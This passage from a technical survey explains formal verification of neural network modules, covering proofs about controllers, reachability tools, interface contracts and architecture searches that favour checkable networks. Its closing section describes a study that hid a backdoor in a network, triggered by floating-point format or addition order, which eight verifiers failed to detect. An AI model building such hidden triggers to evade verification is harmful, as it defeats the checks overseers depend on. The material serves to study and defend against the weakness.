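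The 2022 controller had more than 20,000 neurons, whereas earlier proofs of this type in theorem provers involved networks of 10 or 20 neurons. The Marabou verifier proved that the controller meets its specification. The task is easy, though, since the formula c = x₁ − 2x₀ also satisfies the specification, and Daggitt and colleagues call the size of their network "complete overkill". The example is good evidence that the method can connect a fairly large network to a proof about a system, but it doesn't show that the method can handle difficult control problems.

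In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues repeated the proof in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. All four accept the verifier's result without checking it, so an error in the verifier or in Vehicle's translation could make the final proof invalid. To detect a changed network, Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the file the verifier examined, but so far only Agda and Rocq can use it. Some verifiers can already produce proofs that other software can check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to be able to connect these to Vehicle.

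### A medical device

A harder example in the 2026 paper is a device that gives patients doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network computes the dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system is safe if the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit.

The network's specification says that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would cause on its own must not exceed the limit. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may cause a peak of at most 8. The device must also wait for each dose to peak before giving the next. The drug already in the blood can then only decline from 12, and the new dose never contributes more than 8, so the total stays at or below 20. The next dose therefore starts from a safe concentration, and by induction the concentration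 stays within the limit for any number of doses.

Unlike the model of the car, which moves in separate steps, this proof covers every moment between doses. It needs calculus to find when a dose peaks:

ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ)

Here kₐ describes how quickly the body absorbs the drug, and kₑ describes how quickly the body eliminates it. The result is often irrational, so the verifier cannot represent it exactly. Daggitt and colleagues therefore gave the verifier rational upper and lower bounds on the quantities that depend on the peak time, and proved in Rocq that the bounds are correct.

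The network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou proved that it met the specification. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. The proof relies on a simplified model that treats the body as a single volume of blood. A network that always chose a dose of zero would also count as safe, so the proof does not show that the treatment works.

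### Automatic analysis of the whole loop

Both of these proofs required someone to find a suitable specification and an induction, but reachability analysis requires neither. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all the positions and speeds a car might start with. Software bounds the network's outputs for these states, then computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach before the network acts again. It repeats this for each control step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe throughout those steps.

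*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The next table shows how long three of them took to prove selected properties. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously rather than at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable.

| System | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
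| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The tools also find faults. CORA settled 21 of its 23 problems, proving 14 and finding violations in 7, although one proof covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. One violation involved the double pendulum controller described as "more robust".

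Two of the networks steer the same robot around an obstacle. One was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, which let CORA verify it about 180 times as fast as the other.

The networks in these systems are much smaller than those that verifiers can analyse in isolation. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The longest period is 40 seconds. The tools could solve essentially the same set of problems as in 2025. Daggitt and colleagues point out that tools of this type could not prove the car result, which has no time limit. Reachability analysis is a good choice for short manoeuvres because it needs no new mathematical insight for each system. An inductive proof takes more work but can cover operation with no time limit.

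### How interfaces lose precision

In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set of possible states grew so much that CORA could not prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the benchmark's nonlinear safety rule. In another benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, they suspect the bounds loosened because the network interacts with the cart so often, every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times during the benchmark.

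For example, suppose a number x starts between −1 and 1. At each step, a network outputs u = −x/2, and the machine adds u to x. This halves x, so after ten steps x is within 0.001 of zero.

If the analysis passes on only the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, it must allow for x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, even though the network would never output 0.5 for that input. The new range for x is −1.5 to 1.5. It grows by half at each step, reaching about −58 to 58 after ten steps. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that this kind of analysis essentially treats the network as an adversary. The analysis has to allow for the worst output in the network's range, whatever the state of the machine.

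The crosswind proof avoids this problem. Wind speed and sideways velocity can both grow without limit, so separate ranges for them would soon be too wide to prove anything. But their sum is the distance the car has just moved, and the proof uses this relationship instead.

Two learned modules in series can lose precision in the same way, even without a loop. Suppose a planner receives a car's speed v, between 10 and 30 metres per second, and outputs the distance r that the car needs to keep from the vehicle ahead and the distance p that it plans to keep. A verifier has proved that r is always within 1 metre of 2v and that p is always within 1 metre of 2v + 5. A separate brake module receives r and p and outputs a braking force in percent. A verifier has proved that this force is always within 0.5 of ReLU(r − p).

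The planned distance is always at least 3 metres more than the car needs, because p is at least 2v + 4 and r is at most 2v + 1. The braking force therefore never exceeds 0.5%. If the planner's contract gives only a range for each signal (19 to 61 for r and 24 to 66 for p), the proof must also allow for r = 61 and p = 24. These values cannot occur together, because the first requires a speed of about 30 metres per second and the second about 10. But the proof must still account for the resulting shortfall of 37 metres, which gives a braking force of up to 37.5%.

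| What the contract states | Largest possible r − p | Bound on braking force |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each distance | 37 m | 37.5% |
| The same, for each of 4 speed bands | 7 m | 7.5% |
| The same, for each of 14 speed bands | −0.14 m | 0.5% |
| A range for each distance, and p − r ≥ 3 | −3 m | 0.5% |
| A range for a single signal, p − r | −3 m | 0.5% |

Dividing the speeds into bands doesn't require changing the network, but the engineer has to check every band. With several inputs, the number of combinations of bands grows quickly.

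Adding p − r ≥ 3 to the contract makes the interface richer by relating the two signals. The verifier has to prove this extra fact about the planner, and the engineer has to know that it is useful. Software can also keep such relationships automatically by expressing both distances in terms of v. Subtracting the bounds for r from those for p then cancels v, as x₂ cancelled in the earlier example of linear bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues use linear bounds from verifiers such as CROWN to relate a network's outputs to the state of the machine, and report results for systems with up to 200 state variables. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes another method that preserves linear relationships around the loop. Methods like these can still lose more complicated relationships.

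A designer could instead narrow the interface so that the planner sends only the difference p − r. A simple range is then enough, and the brake module has one fewer input, which usually makes it easier to verify. However, its input no longer indicates whether the car is travelling at 10 or 30 metres per second. If good braking depends on speed, the narrower interface makes the car brake less well.

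Some loss of precision is hard to avoid. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that interval analysis is imprecise for any ReLU network that gives the same output for different inputs. Useful modules often do this. For example, a module that estimates distance from photographs should give the same answer in sunshine and in rain.

An engineer can also give the verifier both modules at once, so that they need no contract between them. Before version 2.0 of the specification language VNN-LIB, this meant merging the networks into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that the merged file then differed from the files engineers deployed. Merging also prevented verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. Version 2.0 can also refer to hidden layers, so an engineer can state a requirement for a signal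 inside a network. Every regular benchmark in the 2026 verification competition had a specification in the new version, but according to Ladner and colleagues, tools fell back on the old version for features they did not support.

Joint verification keeps all the relationships between modules but loses much of the benefit of modularity, because the engineer has to solve a larger problem and solve it again whenever either module changes. A contract that states a few well-chosen relationships is often a better compromise, although someone has to find those relationships.

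### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

For some modules, such as a camera system that estimates distances, nobody can prove a useful guarantee for all inputs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) lets engineers combine proofs with test results and manufacturers' guarantees. Each contract comes with a minimum probability that it holds and a level of confidence in that probability.

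Suppose one module meets its contract with a probability of at least 99% and another with at least 98%. They fail at most 1% and 2% of the time, so at least one of them fails in at most 3% of cases, and both contracts hold at least 97% of the time. In general, the combined probability is at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the two modules tend to fail together. But the guarantee weakens as the number of modules grows. With 100 modules that each meet their contracts 99% of the time, the formula gives zero. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidence levels multiply, so two results with 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of about 99.8%.

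Vin and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car that brakes automatically to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The car measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them in clear air. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong.

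These conditions covered 35% of the simulated situations, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for testing the whole system. Fifteen minutes of testing with the new method gave a better guarantee than eight hours of testing the whole system.

In a second study, a drone flew along a wall in the wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations, and the guaranteed success rate rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The highest failure rate consistent with the evidence therefore fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

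Both results depend on assumptions that the team did not test. For instance, they assumed that full braking slows the car as specified at least 99% of the time, which alone lowers the guarantee by one percentage point. They also replaced the learned camera system with the true distance plus random noise. The braking study therefore shows how to combine evidence, but not how well the method works with a real vision network. The guarantees apply to simulations of limited length.

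The studies also suggest that proofs about systems are becoming much easier to write. The team wrote the car's proofs by hand in the theorem prover Lean, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for a similarly complex drone in a few minutes. These proofs are no less reliable, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every step. If proofs for larger systems can be written as quickly, writing inductive proofs may be less of an obstacle than deciding what each contract should state.

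### Interfaces inside language models

All the contracts above describe signals that people understand, such as a position, a drug concentration or a distance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that the interface of a learned component should define, among other things, units, coordinate systems, how long information is valid, how uncertain it is, and how the component should treat ambiguous or unknown observations.

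The signals between two blocks of a language model have hardly any of these properties. In the smallest version of GPT-2, they consist of 768 numbers for each token. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call the mismatch between the objects a program deals with and the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them the "embedding gap". The gap is very large for the meaning of a sentence but small for a car's position, which the network receives as a single number.

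To write a contract for one block, an engineer would first need an assumption about its inputs. Specifying a range for each of the 768 numbers would be easy, but those ranges would include countless combinations that no text produces. As with the planner and the brake module, the proof would have to cover these impossible cases and might fail because of them. Nobody has a precise description of the combinations that real text produces.

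The guarantee is just as difficult. A verifier might prove that one output always lies between −3 and 5, but this would not help prove that the model gives honest answers. A useful guarantee must describe what the signals mean and how later blocks use them. Since any later block can use anything in the residual stream, there may be no short description. Named concepts, like those in Steerling, make the signals easier to understand, but audits are the only evidence for what the names mean.

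Daggitt and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each network as a single unit, on the grounds that its internal representation has no meaningful parts. They expect that if a proof did need to refer to such parts, engineers could split the network into components with explicit specifications. That is easiest if the designer chooses the components and their interfaces before training.

For existing large models, Zheng and colleagues recommend placing contracts around the model instead of inside it. For example, a model might turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and their positions, while other software checks the list and plans a car's movements. If a monitor detects a problem, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Their paper is mainly a research agenda, but the principle already works for simple specifications. In the crosswind example, a few lines of code could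 force the controller's output to stay within 1.2 of x₁ − 2x₀. The specification would then hold for any network, so there would be no need to analyse its weights. This approach requires someone to write down which outputs are acceptable, which nobody can do for most of the tasks people give language models.

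## Searching for architectures with checkable parts

A designer who wants checkable modules has to choose their types and sizes, the signals that pass between them, and a specification for each one. These choices affect one another. In the braking example, sending a single signal from the planner to the brake module made the proof easy but hid the car's speed. Three modules with 20 options each allow 8,000 combinations, so it makes sense to search for good ones by computer.

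### The three elements of a search

*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) divides neural architecture search (NAS) into a search space, a search strategy and an evaluation. The search space is the set of possible architectures. The strategy determines which to try next. The evaluation gives each candidate one or more scores, usually after some training.

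Researchers have mostly used three strategies to search for architectures. In reinforcement learning, a program proposes architectures and receives a reward when they are accurate. Evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures, makes random changes to good ones and discards bad ones. Differentiable search puts every option into one large network and multiplies each option's output by an adjustable number. It trains these numbers along with the weights, then keeps the options with the largest numbers. Logic gate networks train the mixture of gates at each node in much the same way.

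Early searches trained each candidate separately, which took a lot of computing power. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) lists an evolutionary search that took 3,150 GPU-days to find a classifier with 97.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A later differentiable search reached 97.43% in a tenth of a GPU-day.

Sharing one large network between candidates helps less with verification. A proof covers a network with particular parameters, so it no longer applies once the search has extracted a smaller network and retrained it. Bounds on the shared network can roughly guide the search, but a verifier still has to check the final candidates.

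### The goal as a constrained problem

Let a be an architecture and w(a) the parameters it has after training. An engineer could state the goal as

maximise accuracy(a, w(a))

subject to three conditions:

- The verifier proves every module's specification.
- The total verification time is at most B.
- The audit score is at least U.

The engineer chooses the limits B and U and defines the audit score before the search begins. The score could be the share of interface signals that pass the replacement test described earlier.

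A candidate that lacks a required proof fails these conditions, however accurate it is. Early in a search, though, almost every candidate may fail, and a pass/fail result doesn't show which ones to improve. The search can start with partial scores, such as the fraction of specifications proved or how far a bound is from the required value, and then apply the strict conditions to the finalists.

Changing the training method can also make networks easier to verify, as Liu and colleagues showed. An engineer therefore has to fix the training method in advance or include it in the search space. Otherwise, the search may reject a good architecture because of unsuitable training.

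### What the search space would contain

Suppose a bank wants a network that scores loan applications. One module summarises the applicant's payment history, another compares income with debt, and a third combines their results. The search space could have these rules:

| Element | Rule for the loan network |
|---|---|
| Module types | ReLU, monotone, Lipschitz-bounded or logic gates |
| Size | At most 64 neurons per module and 8 inputs per neuron |
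| Interfaces | "Reliability" and "affordability", each from 0 to 1, where higher is better |
| Wiring | The final module receives only these two signals, and no module receives gender or ethnicity |
| Specifications | Affordability never falls when income rises, and the final score never falls when either signal rises |

Limiting the number of inputs per neuron (fan-in) leaves people fewer connections to trace and gives solvers shorter formulas. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) recommends small networks and piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. It also reports that many narrow layers are generally easier to verify than a few wide ones. That advice reflects experience with the solvers of the time, and the theoretical results showed that deep, narrow networks can also be very hard to verify, so measured verification time is a better guide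 than any fixed rule about shape.

Each interface has a type that specifies the signal's units, range and meaning. The search may connect an output to an input only if the types match and the output's guaranteed range satisfies the input's assumption. This prevents it from connecting a monthly income to a module designed for annual income. Software can check units and ranges, but someone has to audit whether the signal has its stated meaning. The designer can also limit a signal to a small number of possible values, such as ten, which leaves less room for concept leakage.

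The wiring rules prevent modules from bypassing the interfaces, and some properties can be proved from these rules alone. Since gender has no path to the final score, two applicants who differ only in gender receive the same score, whatever the parameters are. A program can verify this by tracing the connections. If income reaches the final module only through affordability, the two specifications together guarantee that the score never falls when income rises.

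AI safety researchers who favour inherently interpretable architectures have proposed similar rules, though more as aspirations than as strict requirements. They would give each function its own module and keep intermediate results in a form, such as a graph, that people can read without another AI's help. They would also start with a small architecture that people definitely understand. Before enlarging it, they would predict what the new version will learn and how quickly, then train it to check. If the prediction were wrong, they would go back to the theory. An architecture search could include this test by asking auditors to predict the behaviour of a few candidates before training them.

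### One pass through the search

A search over the loan networks could repeat six steps:

1. Change an existing candidate, for example by replacing a ReLU module with a monotone one.
2. Check its types, sizes and wiring, and reject it if it breaks a rule.
3. Train it briefly, and drop it if it is much less accurate than the others.
4. Look for counterexamples to each specification, then run the verifier with a time limit. Add any counterexamples to the training data.
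5. Audit the interface signals.
6. Record the scores and use them to choose the next change.

The search runs the fastest checks first. If training takes an hour per proposal and verification takes half an hour, a structural check that rejects 600 of 1,000 proposals saves up to 900 hours. A time-out in the fourth step counts as a failure even if the specification is true, which biases the search towards modules whose properties are easy to prove.

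Proofs about modules can also be reused between candidates. If the search changes one module and freezes the parameters of the other two, the proofs about those two still hold. Retraining all three together would invalidate all their proofs, but it would let the modules adapt to one another and might improve accuracy.

The next table compares four candidates using invented numbers.

| Candidate (invented) | Accuracy | Verification time | Audit score |
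|---|---|---|---|
| A: one large ReLU network | 94% | 600 minutes | 0.20 |
| B: three small ReLU modules | 91% | 40 minutes | 0.70 |
| C: monotone and logic gate modules | 86% | 2 minutes | 0.90 |
| D: three wider ReLU modules | 90% | 90 minutes | 0.65 |

B dominates D, meaning it is better in every column, so there is no reason to choose D. No candidate dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto set. With a budget of 60 minutes and a minimum audit score of 0.6, the best choice is B. If the bank reduces the budget to 10 minutes, it has to choose C and lose five points of accuracy.

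An engineer could instead add the scores, but the result would depend on arbitrary weights. If a full point of audit score is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy, A ranks first, but B ranks first if it is worth 10 and C if it is worth 30. Carmichael and colleagues add that such sums work badly when the scores have very different scales and tend to find candidates in only a small part of the Pareto set. Searching for the whole set lets people see the tradeoffs before they choose.

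### Early searches for verifiable or readable networks

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares designs by hand instead of automating the search. In a standard binarized network, every weight is 1 or −1, so each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer and needs a long logical formula. Narodytska and colleagues let small weights become zero during training. A neuron that depended on x₁ − x₂ + x₃ might then depend only on x₁, so its formula just copies that input.

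On handwritten digits, this reduced the number of nonzero weights from 623,000 to 32,000, while accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. On two harder image sets, accuracy rose by two and four percentage points. The solver mostly ran out of time or memory on the original networks, but on the sparse ones it settled at least 95% of the problems within 100 seconds in all but one test setting.

Narodytska and colleagues also trained neurons to be stable, which made the solver another three to six times faster. But this made one of the digit networks much less robust. For one size of image change, the solver found successful attacks on 43 of 100 images, up from 13 without this training. A search that rewarded only fast verification would have chosen the more vulnerable network.

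Hosseini and colleagues automated the search and made robustness part of its objective. Their differentiable search minimises

L − γR

where L is the prediction error on validation data, R is a measure of robustness and γ controls its importance. In one version, R comes from linear bounds on the shared network's outputs. The other version uses a cheaper approximation based on how quickly the outputs change with the input.

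The version with certified bounds found a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 97.4% accurate, or 59.9% under a strong attack. The best earlier robust search achieved 97.5% and 56.8%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average change that provably left a prediction intact rose from 0.0040 to 0.0049 per pixel. These gains are modest, and the search took four days on one GPU instead of less than half a day. The approximate version reached 0.0048 with at most a quarter of the computation. This suggests using approximations during a search and computing certified bounds only for the final candidates.

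Hosseini and colleagues write that their methods are guaranteed to obtain robust architectures, but the search objective rewards robustness without guaranteeing it. The final network is also larger than the one used in the search and is trained from scratch, so they had to calculate new bounds for it.

Carmichael and colleagues searched for networks that are both accurate and easier to understand. They measured ease of understanding with a score called "introspectability". To compute it, they averaged each neuron's value over the images in each class, which gave one list of numbers per class, and then took the average cosine distance between these lists. This distance is 0 if two lists are proportional and 1 if they are at right angles, so a high score means that the network responds differently to different classes.

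The search chose one of five operations for each of six connections in a repeated block, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible designs. The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II kept candidates from across the Pareto set. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Objective | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 |
| Accuracy and introspectability | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 |

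The most accurate networks were usually not the most introspectable. Networks with high introspectability scores were better for finding mislabeled training images, so the measure has some practical value. But it does not test whether anyone can explain a module. On a harder image set, adding it to the objective barely raised the highest score.

*Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures* (Cui and Zhu, 2021) searches for short programs with trainable parts. A grammar lists the permitted pieces, such as addition, "if-then-else" and small functions of named features, together with the types of input each accepts. The search minimises a program's prediction error plus the number of grammar rules it uses, which favours simple programs.

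One of the resulting programs detects whether one mouse is sniffing another. At each moment, it multiplies a score based on the mice's positions by a score based on the distance between them. The program is easy to read. Programs for this task averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 85% for a recurrent neural network. The gap was larger for recognising human actions, where the programs reached 34% and the recurrent network 43%.

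Even these programs need careful reading, because Cui and Zhu made "if" trainable by replacing it with a smooth mixture of both branches. If the condition has a value of 0.5, the program combines about 62% of the "then" result with 38% of the "else" result, whereas a programmer would expect only the "then" result. Cui and Zhu suggest formal reasoning about such programs as future work.

Jin, Phothilimthana and Roy (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search using Property Guided Synthesis*, also bring proofs into the search. Their system, αNAS, selects part of a network and works out that part's properties, such as its depth, the shape of its outputs and how it mixes its inputs. It changes one or more of these properties at random, then builds a replacement with the new properties, one operation at a time. Each operation must bring the replacement closer to the target properties, so αNAS doesn't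 have to search through billions of possible replacements.

αNAS infers the properties from the structure alone, without running the network, and the inference is sound. Starting from a vision transformer, it found a network with 30% fewer parameters and no loss of accuracy after trying about 800 candidates. Jin and colleagues used properties that help predict performance and did not consider safety. But the same technique would suit some of the rules for the loan network, such as the absence of any path from gender to the score. The search would then build only candidates that obey the rule and would not waste time generating and rejecting others.

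### Searches run by language models

Language models can write an architecture as code, so they can propose designs that no one listed in advance. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, which uses language models to propose architectures, fix errors in their code and analyse the results. They used it to search for better forms of linear attention, a type of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

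ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 beat the baseline, DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art for that setting. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored an average of 0.97 points above DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a leading human design.

Each candidate's score is the average of three terms. The first rewards lower prediction error, the second rewards better benchmark results, and the third is another language model's opinion of the design, based on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. A simple design may be easier to audit, but neither proofs nor audit experiments affect the score.

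The five best designs send information along several parallel paths, and learned gates control how much each path contributes. A rule against bypasses would exclude some designs like these, so limiting the search to checkable networks may miss better-performing designs.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that divides the work between a language model and an evolutionary search. The language model first designs and tests complete networks. It then turns the best one into a scaffold with up to 20 named slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot. An ordinary evolutionary search then looks for the best combination of modules. Making every operation a slot would have created about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

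AgentNAS beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. On one image task, the search over slots reduced the error from 45.1% to 38.7%, but on two other tasks it did not improve on the language model's own design. Weaker language models sometimes failed to produce a usable set of slots.

Of the searches run by language models, AgentNAS comes closest to the structure needed to find checkable networks. The alternatives for each slot in a network play the same role, but that role has no specification, and the search selects alternatives by their performance on validation data. Jeong and colleagues note that developers can impose limits, such as a maximum number of parameters, by rejecting candidates that exceed them. Once each slot has a specification, developers could add a verification budget in the same way.

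*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a family tree of all the architectures its language models have written. To decide which branch to develop, the system averages only the best results among each architecture's descendants. If four descendants score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the top half averages 0.85, while all four average 0.55. This stops failed experiments from hiding a promising branch, which could be useful in a search where most proofs fail. The reward combines validation performance with a bonus for using fewer parameters. The best designs had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10.

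### A search that requires proof

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) comes closest to using proof success as an objective. Hara and Watanabe train small networks to recognise relationships, such as whether a person has a sister or whether one point in a graph can be reached from another in at most six steps. Trainable switches select neurons and connections, so training determines the structure and the parameters together.

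Software then extracts a logical formula from the network and proves that the two always agree. It also compares this formula with the correct one. The search accepts a network only if both checks succeed, which proves that the network gives the right answer for families or graphs of any size. Both checks succeeded in 96 of 140 attempts, at least once for each of the 14 tasks.

An accepted network becomes a frozen module for later tasks. For example, the six-step module combines the earlier two-step and four-step modules. When the earlier modules provide enough information, the new network has no direct access to the original data, so it cannot bypass them. Switching off any required module must also increase errors, which ensures that the network uses each one.

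Requiring a proof exposed mistakes that testing had missed. Two networks that counted connections made no errors on the validation and test data, but the software could not prove them correct. Their formulas showed that they worked only if at least one point in the graph was not red.

In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe fed counterexamples back into training. The number of proved networks rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 on one task and from 2 to 5 out of 10 on another. This is good evidence that a verifier can guide a search as well as check its results, though the experiment used only two simple tasks and very small networks. The method also needs the correct formula in advance, and anyone who has that formula could run it directly instead of using a network.

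Training data still determine most of the adjustments, while the verifier determines what to accept and when to continue. No other recent search appears to use proof success even to this extent, and none appears to use audit results as its objective, though examples may exist. The table summarises what each automated search rewards.

| Search | What it selects | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Operations in an image classifier | Accuracy and estimated or certified robustness |
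| Carmichael and colleagues | Operations in a repeated block | Accuracy and different responses to different classes |
| Cui and Zhu | A program from a grammar | Accuracy and simplicity |
| Jin and colleagues | Parts with chosen properties | Accuracy and efficiency |
| Xu and colleagues | Code for linear attention | Performance and a language model's opinion |
| Jeong and colleagues | Modules for named slots | Performance |
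| Yu and colleagues | Code for a whole network | Performance and small size |
| Hara and Watanabe | Neurons, connections and earlier modules | Fit to examples, with proof required for acceptance |

### How a search can exploit a weak measure

A module that always gives the same output is perfectly robust, monotone in every input and fair to every group, and it takes almost no time to verify. A search that rewards only these properties may well find such a module. Carmichael and colleagues similarly found that some of their networks scored highly on introspectability but classified images no better than chance. When they compared sets of candidates, they gave no credit for accuracy below chance.

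Requiring a minimum accuracy solves this problem only if the test data are suitable. In Hara and Watanabe's largest test graphs, every correct answer in the six-step task was "yes", so a module that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A network can also be accurate overall while one of its modules does nothing. Switching off each module in turn, as Hara and Watanabe did, reveals such a module.

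Weak specifications are just as easy to exploit. Hara and Watanabe tried a checker that tested only general properties, such as whether adding connections to a graph could remove connections from the output. A module that always output "yes" or always output "no" would pass. With counterexamples, this checker accepted all ten networks on each task, but four were wrong on the first task and eight on the second. Before starting a search, an engineer can test each specification on deliberately useless modules and strengthen it if any pass.

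Some robustness measures can improve without the classifier becoming any harder to attack. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 10 makes them a tenth as sensitive to the input, which improves the robustness measure that needs less compute in Hosseini and colleagues' search. But the classifier chooses the same labels, and the same attacks still work. The prediction error partly counteracts this, because it is lower when correct answers are confident. The guaranteed distance for Lipschitz-bounded modules is a better measure, because rescaling the scores does not change it.

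Introspectability has a similar weakness. Suppose a network has two neurons whose average value is 1 for both cats and dogs, so the distance between the classes is 0. An added block outputs (10, 0) for cats and (0, 10) for dogs, but the network never uses these results. The average values become (1, 1, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 10), and the distance rises to 0.98, although the network is no easier to understand. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that useless blocks at the end of a network could inflate the score. A search can guard against this by first removing every part that does not affect the network's output.

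A search may also move difficult work into modules that nobody is measuring. If the verification budget covers only the final module of the loan network, the search can make that module trivial and move the decision into an unverified one. The budget and the audit should therefore cover every module. If some modules have no useful specification, the designer can at least limit their size and the number of values they can send.

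When a language model judges designs, the search may learn to raise the judge's ratings without improving the designs. In ASI-ARCH, improvements in error and benchmark results add less and less to the score as they grow, so the judge's ratings have more influence later in the search. Xu and colleagues intended this influence to encourage more principled and diverse designs. The ratings kept rising, but either better designs or a search that had learned to raise them could explain this. Ratings from people, or from a different model that the search never uses, would help distinguish these explanations.

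Xu and colleagues did include other safeguards. They stopped runs with suspiciously low error and checked that changing later words did not affect the model's calculations for earlier ones, since a model with access to the next word does not have to predict it. They also tested the best designs at larger sizes and on six new benchmarks. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on the new ones. The finalists still improved on DeltaNet, but probably by less than the search results suggested.

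Some of this decline is expected whenever a search picks the best of many noisy results. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true audit score of 0.60, and each measurement has a typical random error of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.73, enough to pass a threshold of 0.70. Auditing the winner again with new data would usually give a score close to 0.60. The final audit should therefore use tests that the search did not use.

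If a sound verifier proves that a module meets its specification, the result is equally certain whether the search tried one candidate or a million. But if the verifier has a bug, a longer search is more likely to produce a faulty module that it wrongly approves. Suppose the bug lets through one faulty module in 10,000. An engineer who checks ten modules will probably never encounter it, while a search that checks 100,000 faulty modules would wrongly approve about ten. If these score well on everything else, the search may favour them. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the selected module with a second, independent verifier, or by requiring proofs that a separate program can check.

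## What a proof about a module does not establish

A module could still cause an accident after a verifier has proved that it meets its specification. The program that runs may differ from the function the verifier analysed, or the verifier may have a bug. The specification may leave out something important, or the engineers' assumptions about the world may be false.

### Rounding and the order of operations

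Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to 1,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The order of operations therefore matters:

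(1,000,000 + 0.02) − 1,000,000 = 0

(1,000,000 − 1,000,000) + 0.02 = 0.02

With real numbers, both answers would be 0.02. Engineers often do not control the order of operations, because it can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid a second behaviour in a digit-recognition network. They added neurons that calculate 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and used the result to trigger the second behaviour. The same weights classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

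Another version's behavior depended on the order of addition. On a GPU, its accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the researchers processed ten images at a time instead of one. The researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. None could reliably detect the trigger based on number format or the hardest of the three triggers based on the order of addition.

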